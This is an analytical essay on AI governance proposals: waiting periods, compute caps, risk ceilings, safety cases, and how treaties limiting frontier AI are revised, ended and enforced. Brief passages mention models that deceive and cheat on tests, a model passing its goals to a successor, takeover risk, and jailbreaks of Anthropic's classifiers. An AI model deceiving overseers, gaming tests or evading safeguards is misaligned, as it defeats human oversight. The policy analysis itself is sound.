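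A fixed delay is easy to measure once the parties agree when it starts. annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that the company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact parameters. A different model would have a different hash, so the company could not later pass off a newer version as the registered one. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the company could use the registered version only for safety testing. It could keep training the model during this time, because a ban on further training would encourage companies to register fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused.

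A company might try to avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. If the rule applied to gains of 10% on an agreed index, and each version scored 4% higher than the one before, the third version would score about 12% higher than that model and would have to wait.

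Checking what people do with a model is harder. Auditors would have to examine the model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. A company could describe research as safety testing. AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to game. A company could also let an outside firm do research with the new model and then buy the results.

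### How much time a waiting period buys

AI Futures Project estimates the effect of such rules with a computer model that predicts when AI will reach certain milestones. Lifland reports results for AI that fully automates AI research and for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

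| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

All of these figures are model outputs, and Lifland's are medians of wide distributions. The longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The 14-day figures assume the company follows the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same model.

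The model's forecasts have also changed a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the date of fully automated coding three to five years later than in the previous version, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. An estimated delay can be more reliable than an estimated date, since errors that affect both scenarios partly cancel out. But a waiting period works by reducing AI's contribution to research, and the new version changed the estimate of that contribution.

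The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A simplified calculation shows when a wait matters more. Suppose AI does all the research, and its ability would grow at a rate a if the company could use each new model at once. With a waiting period of L, the company has to use models that are L out of date. If ability now grows at a rate k, those models are only e^(−kL) times as capable as the newest ones, and progress slows in proportion:

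k = a × e^(−kL)

Solving this for k gives the time that AI would take to double in ability.

| Doubling time without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.3 months | 10.7 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2 months | 4.3 months |

A 60-day wait barely affects slow progress but halves the speed of a process that would otherwise double every month. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's comparison of a waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The comparison is apt in that the wait restrains recursive self-improvement most when self-improvement is fastest. The rule also doesn't require anyone to find the point where self-improvement starts. AI Futures Project adds that people who don't expect a runaway process might accept the rule, because they would expect it to cause little delay. But ability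 still grows exponentially in every case in the table.

Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. No specific incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers are still working during the delay, so they can start the training run with better methods than they would have had in November. The delay may therefore be a commercial sacrifice and still have little effect on when AI becomes dangerous.

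### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

Governments could instead limit the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. One of AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for training new models and all other work on capabilities. Companies would keep most of their revenue, which makes the limit easier for them to accept than a halt.

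Auditors would measure how much chip time went to each purpose. They could come from the government or from independent organisations, but they would need extensive access to the company's systems. If the penalties were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient.

A company can disguise research as work for customers. It might have an outside firm use the company's model to produce training data and then buy the data, or it might train on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers.

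Safety research is harder to define, since most research probably improves both safety and capability, and a company understands its own work better than any regulator does. AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used its safety allocation to make its models more capable would then be funding research that its competitors could also use. But companies would avoid running safety experiments on their best production systems, because publication would reveal how those systems work. AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions and start the allocation at about 5% of compute, which is small enough to do little harm if companies used it all on capabilities. Regulators could raise the share to 25% once the rules worked.

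### Caps on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a direct cap on compute for capabilities research, which includes training, experiments, data preparation, and any use of existing models to help with these. This cap covers much more than the one in the MIRI draft, which limits single training runs.

The company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, how long it ran, and which code and data it used. It would convert time on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that isn't pacing uses about two thirds of its compute for capabilities and 19% for customers. With pacing, it uses about 20% for capabilities and 51% for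 customers.

The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classified as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of this compute had gone to capabilities, the sample would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only a hundredth had, the chance would be 26%. An auditor would still have to recognise that the project was capabilities work.

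Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified work and about compute that a company uses elsewhere without declaring it. Auditors also can't read what the models did for customers who pay for a service that keeps no transcripts. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% of total compute. A company with a 15% cap could then still use 21%. They want companies to report the figures in documents that carry legal penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

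In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

A percentage cap loses its effect as companies buy more chips. If a company cut its research share from 64% to 15% but tripled its total compute each year, its research compute would return to the original amount in about 16 months. A cap on the amount of research compute, or on how fast it may grow, would last longer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length, so a doubling time of seven months would become 14. The result assumes that AI cannot set off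 runaway progress through better software alone, so it doesn't cover the case that worries Amodei most.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes combining a hard cap on research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. It would also limit individual training runs as a further safeguard. The tax would give companies a reason to economise on compute even well below the cap, so setting the cap at exactly the right level would matter less.

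### Ceilings on estimated risk

Speed limits slow every company, including one that has found a safe way to continue. AI Futures Project's best guess at an ideal system would limit risk directly. A government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The regulator would average the estimates. If the average exceeded a set ceiling, the company would have to reduce its risk by slowing down, strengthening its safeguards or switching to safer methods.

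The project's example is a ceiling of 1% a month for each of three companies. The chance that none of them causes a takeover in 17 months is

0.99^(3 × 17) = 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.60,

so the total risk is about 40%. AI Futures Project worked backwards to the 1%. It assumed that a race at full speed from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts would take a year and a half and carry a 75% risk. It also assumed that the United States could reduce this to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. A 75% risk over 18 months corresponds to about 2.5% a month for each company, so the ceiling would remove some 60% of the monthly risk.

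A monthly ceiling limits how fast risk accumulates but not the total. If the three companies took three years and each stayed at 1% a month, the total risk would be 66%. To keep it at 40%, the regulator would have to set the ceiling just below 0.5%. With a 1% ceiling, a fourth company would raise the 17-month total from 40% to about 50%. A fixed monthly ceiling could also favour a company that finished quickly, although the purpose was to slow companies down.

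AI Futures Project calls its own example, a 1% risk per month, enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times greater per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The project still thinks companies might find 1% extremely difficult to achieve because their systems would be changing so quickly.

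The result would depend heavily on who the assessors were. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. The average is about 1.9%, so the company has to act. Without the third assessor, the average would be 0.3%, and the company could carry on. Informed people disagree about AI risk by at least this much, and companies would press for assessors who, like the first, saw little risk. A government could also use the appointments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute would be harder to misuse this way because it applies equally to all companies.

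Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. "More than a billion people are dead" is a clear criterion, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before it was met. "The chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centres" would be met earlier, but people could argue about whether it had happened.

Outside assessors have only recently begun to work inside companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements give less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. AI Futures Project notes that METR's earlier report on several companies gave no numerical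 estimates of risk, which a ceiling on estimated risk would require.

### The dispute over safety cases

Amodei also wants to tie the pace of AI development to its safety, but without a numerical ceiling. Ortutay quotes his proposal for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. Companies would assess each new frontier model, and so would government agencies or licensed testers. The government could then block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

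Under such a rule, a company would normally have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a model's risk is below a stated level. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, AI Futures Project published a post against relying on safety cases, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). Westover argues that even if we could always tell whether releasing a given model would cause direct harm, it would be a mistake to block only the dangerous releases. Thieves could steal a nearly dangerous model, or the recipe for one, from a company with poor security. And if developers wait until danger is near before slowing down, slowing down may take longer than they expect.

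No such box exists. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to make judgements without agreed principles, under pressure from companies and investors to approve. Companies would probably continue as before, but with the assessors' approval. They might also avoid tests that could bring out bad behaviour in their models.

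Westover adds that a promise to stop later is hard to believe, but a company that slows down now shows it is serious. The threshold game with unknown odds supports this. As a stopgap, Westover would bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or cap their research compute at a fixed amount, such as a tenth of what they were using for all purposes at the end of 2026. The companies would use the time to improve security and develop a science of risk assessment, while governments tried to negotiate an international ban.

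The objection that limits take effect too late applies only partly to Amodei's proposal, which covers training as well as release. But to block a training run, assessors have to predict a model's abilities before it exists, and such predictions have been unreliable. The objection that the needed science is missing is stronger, as Anthropic's trouble with its biology threshold illustrates.

Unlike safety cases, fixed speed limits don't reward companies for being careful. A company that catches its model trying to pass on its own goals to its successor should withdraw the model, but a waiting period only postpones its use. A compute cap gives a company no reason to choose a design that is less efficient but easier to monitor. AI Futures Project also concedes that limiting research to a constant share of compute adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The time would be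 more useful later, when the risks were greater and AI could help with safety research.

The two sides are closer than Westover's title suggests. Amodei also wants a waiting period, and Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, though he expects the decisions to be contested. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can yet assess risk well enough for the pace of AI development to depend on those assessments. Until someone shows that assessors' estimates predict anything, it seems safer to begin with limits that don't need them.

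### What the extra time is for

Amodei's case for slowing down depends on what researchers would do with the time. Today's models can deceive people and cheat on tests, so researchers can study these faults directly. In the September essay, Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If companies had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the chance of a serious failure. The public would also have more time to decide how to use the technology.

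Gould and Bostock object that Amodei's own proposal would not delay superintelligence by a year. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays it by about two days. At that rate, a year's delay would take a waiting period of about six months, which is what Westover recommends.

Häggström, who thinks that a driver in fog near a precipice should stop, makes a similar calculation for Anthropic's 14 days. If six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waits, humanity gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers even this optimistic, because the point of no return may be fewer than six generations away. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do.

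The objection is convincing against the 14-day wait, since neither 84 days nor the modelled 37 is much time to solve a research problem that has been open for years. It is less convincing against a delay of one or two years. Developers who slow down enough to study the risks may find out where the danger threshold is. But slowing down is a complete plan only if they will also stop when they can't find it, and Amodei hasn't said what evidence would make Anthropic stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without arguing that careful work can make the risks very small.

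The United States may not be able to take two years by itself. AI Futures Project estimates that the country leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, longer than the current lead, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models.

### Choosing a rate or a level of risk

Two governments could negotiate a speed limit without locating the danger point, but they would have to choose a number, and no scientific finding determines what it should be. Proposed waiting periods already range from 10 days to nine months, and proposed caps on research range from zero to about a fifth of a company's compute. The governments could also disagree about when to start. Everyone at AI Futures Project would slow AI down aggressively once it could replace all human software engineers, which their median forecasts put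 between 2027 and 2030. Some think it would be clearly good to start now, while others expect little or no benefit from doing so. If governments waited until AI could replace all software engineers, it might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that it had reached that one.

A badly chosen speed is usually easier to correct than a badly chosen stopping point. If 60 days proves too short for one model, governments can require a longer wait for the next, provided the first did no irreparable harm. With each new model, each side can also see whether the other keeps its word. Groups in the threshold experiments generally did better when they played over several rounds and could see each other's payments.

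But a speed limit alone doesn't stop development before the danger point. Suppose again that the danger point is equally likely to fall at any of the next ten model generations. Halving the speed of AI development delays each 10% step in risk but doesn't remove any of them. The total risk falls only if people use the extra time to make later generations safer or to learn enough to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the right pace is the speed at which safety research raises the safe level of capability. Nobody can currently measure that speed, so setting the pace this way replaces uncertainty about where the danger lies with uncertainty about how fast safety research is advancing.

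A risk ceiling requires governments to agree on how much risk to accept, which is a question of values, and on how much risk a company poses, which is a question of fact. If one government wants a ceiling of 0.1% a month and the other wants 1%, they can settle on a figure in between. But if American assessors then put a company's risk at 0.1% and Chinese assessors put it at 5%, the two governments would disagree about whether the company had broken the agreement. A limit on pace is easier to check, because inspectors from both countries could count the days since a company registered a model. A risk ceiling is more likely to work first within one country, where a single government can appoint the assessors and settle their disagreements.

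## Revising and ending an agreed limit

Governments will probably have to set a limit before they know much about the danger, whatever they decide to limit. They will therefore want a way to change the limit later, and they will have to decide what could end it.

### Why a movable limit is easier to sign and harder to keep

A government that signs a permanent cap will permanently lose the benefits of better AI if the cap turns out to be needlessly strict. If the cap comes up for review in three years, the government risks only three years of those benefits. Scheduled reviews also help governments that disagree about the risks to settle on a cap. One may expect researchers to show that more capable AI is safe, while the other expects them to find new dangers. Both can accept the same provisional cap, because each expects the evidence to support the change it wants.

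Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments' views on AI will probably change faster than their views on most subjects. A government that changes its mind and sees no legal way out may break the agreement. This is more likely if other members can't switch off its data centres and the main penalty is damage to its reputation.

If a limit can be revised, people will try to revise it whatever the evidence shows. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition for loosening a cap, whether or not the risk has fallen. Other groups may work just as hard to keep the cap after it has stopped being useful. Revision also weakens a limit as a focal point, because neither country can expect the other to treat the number as settled. Both then have a reason to stockpile chips and ideas for a higher limit. Anthropic rewrote its thresholds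 repeatedly within three years without having to bargain with a rival.

Much then depends on who has to agree to a change, and on what happens if they can't agree.

### Who can move the cap in the MIRI draft

In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China initially form an Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. The Council appoints a Director-General to run the agreement's technical body, which can propose changes to the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research.

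If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can tighten the cap immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it.

The evidence would come from models that developers train legally, below the cap. The technical body could test these models to find out how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute. It would also watch for better ways of using old models, such as a prompting method that makes one of them much more capable. Governments might receive a summary of the results but would not get access to each other's models.

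Tests of models trained within the cap are better at showing that the cap should be lowered than that it can safely be raised. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is too high if a model trained with 10²³ FLOP turns out to be capable of dangerous hacking. Even if every permitted model is harmless, though, a model trained with ten times as much compute may not be. The technical body could raise the cap in small steps and test the new models after each one, but every step would carry some risk.

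The double veto makes the cap hard to loosen, as Scher and colleagues intend. It also makes the cap hard to tighten, and a fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve. The agreement schedules a review conference every three years. If the ban on algorithm research failed and efficiency kept tripling each year, a cap left unchanged for three years would allow models as capable as those that needed 27 times as much compute at the start of that period. A country that wanted a looser limit could get one by vetoing every change. Negotiators could prevent this with a formula that automatically lowers the cap when tests show that algorithms have improved.

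An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the decision to a larger group, a 15-member council that included the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the council could not reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide. Ten members made a quorum, so six votes could have changed the cap even if both the United States and China objected. This rule avoids deadlock, but neither country would be likely to sign a treaty that contains it.

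In the earlier version, any country could block an amendment to the main text. In the newer version, the Executive Council adopts amendments alone, and other countries can only make recommendations. The United States and China could therefore act faster, but every other member would have to accept rules that the two could rewrite without its consent.

Both versions of the agreement last indefinitely. A country may leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

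### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a tested procedure for changing its limits without renegotiating the whole treaty. Since 1990 its parties have had to review the limits at least every four years, with advice from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts. They can then further cut the production or consumption of the listed chemicals. The amended text published by METI, Japan's economy and trade ministry, requires the secretariat to circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it.

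The parties must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change. In an early version of the text published by the UN Environment Programme, this majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. A 1990 amendment replaced that test with separate majorities among developing and developed countries. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

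The parties have used this procedure to tighten their limits quickly. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties agreed to end nearly all of it by 1996. According to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments were binding on all parties and took effect the following September. No parliament had to ratify them. The procedure works only for chemicals the treaty already lists. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

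An AI agreement could copy that division by letting members change the compute cap by vote but requiring fresh consent for a new kind of limit, such as one on how companies use finished models. Other features would be harder to copy. Scientists could measure damage to the ozone layer while the limits were in force, so they had evidence for each cut long before a catastrophe. Industry also found substitutes for CFCs, which made stricter limits cheaper to obey, whereas better algorithms reduce the cost of breaking a compute cap. A change to the Protocol normally takes at least a year from proposal to effect, so the thirty-day emergency power in the MIRI draft suits AI better.

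The voting rule would cause the most trouble. Counting consumption gave the heaviest users of the chemicals extra power to block a change. If an AI agreement counted chips in the same way, and the United States owned more than half of the members' total, it would have a veto that China lacked. China would presumably insist on one too, which would recreate the double veto.

### How comparable treaties end

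Finke examined how the Montreal Protocol and other major treaties on weapons and the environment can end. The treaties set dates or provide a way for a dissatisfied member to leave, but none specifies which real-world conditions would end its limits altogether.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
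| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| START, 1991 (US and Soviet nuclear arms) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | 6 months | It ran its full term |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

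Many arms treaties let a member leave over "extraordinary events" and judge for itself which events are extraordinary. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush cited possible missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, blaming American hostility, and many governments still don't accept that it validly left. Such a clause allows a government that changes its mind to leave, whether or not the original danger has passed.

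### What could justify raising the limit

Finke uses the term relaxation condition for a condition that, once met, raises an agreement's limit. He imagines a cap on training compute, signed by China and the members of NATO, that rises in several steps. He then judges possible conditions by four tests:

- Accuracy: does the condition track whether the risk has really fallen, even when people try to manipulate it?
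- Sovereignty: does it leave each government a plausible way out if its assessment changes?
- Verifiability: can everyone tell whether the condition has been met?
- Precedent: has something similar worked in earlier treaties?

Finke lists them in order of importance, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that feared AI less would care more about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

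| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit stays | Medium | Low | High | Low or medium |
| A fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

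These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some look generous. Finke rates a record without incidents medium for accuracy, although he doubts that people can learn much about AI beyond the limit from safe experience with limited AI. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could also stage an incident. The high rating for verifiability is also doubtful, since people often disagree about whether the AI, its user or its maker caused the harm.

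An agreement with no relaxation condition could still end. Under the general law of treaties, the parties can end one at any time if they all agree. A party may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that this might apply if a country outside the agreement came close to building frontier AI. But the rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, so it would be hard to apply to a possibility they had discussed while drafting the agreement.

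A fixed term is simple and familiar, but reaching its end date doesn't show that the risk has fallen. Companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the last year preparing for a burst of development, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby.

A global AI project could balance progress against safety research without fear of being overtaken. It would need cooperation that may be unprecedented, and it might become more powerful than any of its members. If the agreement required a particular country to join the project before the limit could rise, that country could keep the limit in place by staying out. The project would still have to decide when its own work was safe enough to continue.

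### The difficulty of defining "safe to resume"

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition on Finke's list, because it concerns the risk itself. A council of experts could measure it by estimating the chance that unrestricted AI would cause human extinction within 25 years, and comparing that with the chance if the agreement continued. But governments might weigh extinction against mass unemployment differently from the council, or accept more or less risk, so they would be reluctant to let the council's estimate bind them.

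The alternative is a list of technical problems, like the prizes that mathematicians offer for famous proofs. Finke sketches three:

- Researchers could prove mathematically that an AI system meets stated safety requirements. Many developers think this is impossible for the systems they build.
- A capable model could resist every attempt to make it give harmful answers, within a set amount of testing.
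- Researchers could explain a capable model's outputs completely, in terms of concepts that people understand. Nobody has agreed on exactly what would count as success.

The second shows that whether a model passes can depend on how a treaty defines failure and how long testers try. Finke cites Anthropic's 2025 test of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block harmful requests and answers. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a filtered model. They got many harmful answers, but none of them got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. When Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public, several people got all ten answers within five days. The model would have failed the first test if a treaty forbade any harmful answer, but passed if failure meant answering all ten questions. To choose the standard and the number of hours, negotiators would need to know how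 hard criminals would try and how much harm one success could do.

Each of these conditions also needs a capability level. A method that makes today's models safe may fail on much more capable ones, so "safe to resume" has to mean "safe up to a stated level". Stating that level requires knowing that the danger point lies above it. The parties lacked this knowledge when they chose the original limit, and its absence is also the main objection to making the pace of AI development depend on safety cases.

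The problem becomes more manageable once a limit exists. The parties need to judge only the next step, not every level up to superintelligence, and they can use whatever researchers have learned in the meantime. If the limit stays in force until the parties agree to raise it, companies also have to wait while the parties disagree, instead of carrying on as they would without a limit.

### A fixed term, then conditions from a new body

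Finke proposes an agreement that would restrict AI at once and leave the conditions for relaxing the restrictions until later, rather than recommending any one of these milestones by itself. The agreement would last five years, during which an organisation set up at the start would work out the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to agree on the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

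Finke's proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they were ready to restrict anything. The restrictions came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke puts the restrictions first and postpones only the rules for loosening them.

This avoids asking negotiators for an answer that nobody has, but it gives an advantage to whoever wants to resume development. A government could reject every condition the organisation proposed, refuse the extension, and wait for the agreement to end. In the MIRI draft, a deadlock leaves the limit in place. For that reason, governments would probably be more willing to sign Finke's version, but it would also be more likely to lapse. He suggests that approval from some of the parties might be enough to move to the next phase,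 but the parties would first have to agree on whose approval counts.

Until then, a party could leave over extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has been far behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. In that case, members should be able to leave before the data centre is finished. The fastest planned construction of a frontier data centre of about a gigawatt takes 12 months, but builders have completed a smaller frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four. This is fairly short, as about 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

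The calculation assumes that reaching the limit requires a frontier data centre. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider could reach the limit in 12 days with a thousand H100s, and might need far less than four months to install them. A short notice period also gives the remaining members less time to prepare for a departure. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

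### Why a halt becomes harder to enforce

An agreement may need revision even if nobody learns anything new about the danger, because cheating becomes easier over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how quickly this could happen by modeling two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power. The gap between their AI models stays the same, but a country that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with, so it takes less time to pass the level at which they stopped.

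In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind when the halt begins. Before the halt, about 81% of its progress came from copying the leader's methods. There is less to copy as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the halt and the leader stood still. Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the breach and restart its own programme. The window shrinks as computing power doubles every six months.

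Whether the halt lasts depends on the cost of watching for cheats. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in a race. If q is the chance of being caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q,

which means that q must be at least 32%. Suppose inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the window is w months long. Then q = 1 − e^(−mw), and it reaches 32% when

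m × w ≈ 0.383.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring, which lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. A halt raises that payoff by 1.5 compared with a race (2.5 − 1.0), and a country won't accept a monitoring loss larger than this gain. So m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056, and the shortest workable window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

| Month of the halt | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed, as a share of the most the countries would pay for |
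|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 57% |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 67% |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 80% |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 97% |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 120% |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would accept what that would require.

A fixed standard for detection can fail in the same way. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find any breach within a year, which is just fast enough at the start. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower has already been ahead of the leader for more than a month.

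Deterrence in this model also gives little protection against a country that cheats anyway. A 32% chance of being caught makes cheating unprofitable, but it leaves the cheater a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than the countries would pay for even on the first day. Governments that feared superintelligence would probably value the halt more highly than the countries in Gan's example do, and spend more on monitoring to protect it.

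### What the dates depend on

Gan stresses that the payoffs and costs are illustrations, not estimates. Changing one assumption at a time greatly changes when the agreement ends.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the halt is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
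| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control over AI in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research makes the halt more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a three-year halt by about a third. When he applies that cut to the example, each country gains more by complying and will pay for more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

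The level of danger also matters. The example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In Gan's simulation of AI development, the chance is 80%, so the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach by racing. The leader's threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

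Three other assumptions probably make the halt look more fragile than it would be. Gan treats passing the frozen level as a decisive victory, although in the simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. The follower can also put its whole research programme into cheating, whereas inspectors who tracked chips would leave it only the chips they had missed. And the countries can't renegotiate as the window shrinks. But Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that inspection reveals no military or commercial secrets. False alarms and leaked secrets would make a real agreement harder to sustain.

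Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the halt in the main example. Gan doesn't calculate a window for the fifth year, but his equations put the follower's catch-up time at only about a month by then. The halt would stay supportable for all five years only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what he assumes. The same applies to Finke's recommended five-year term if the limit is strict enough to stop progress.

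That result depends on computing power doubling every six months for five years, a thousandfold increase. Companies that could not train better models might buy far fewer chips, and the agreement could also limit their purchases. If research capacity stopped growing when the halt began, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months or slightly more, and the halt in Gan's main example would have no end date. Negotiators who want a five-year pause therefore need to limit chip production as well as chip use, or make inspection much cheaper before the second year ends.
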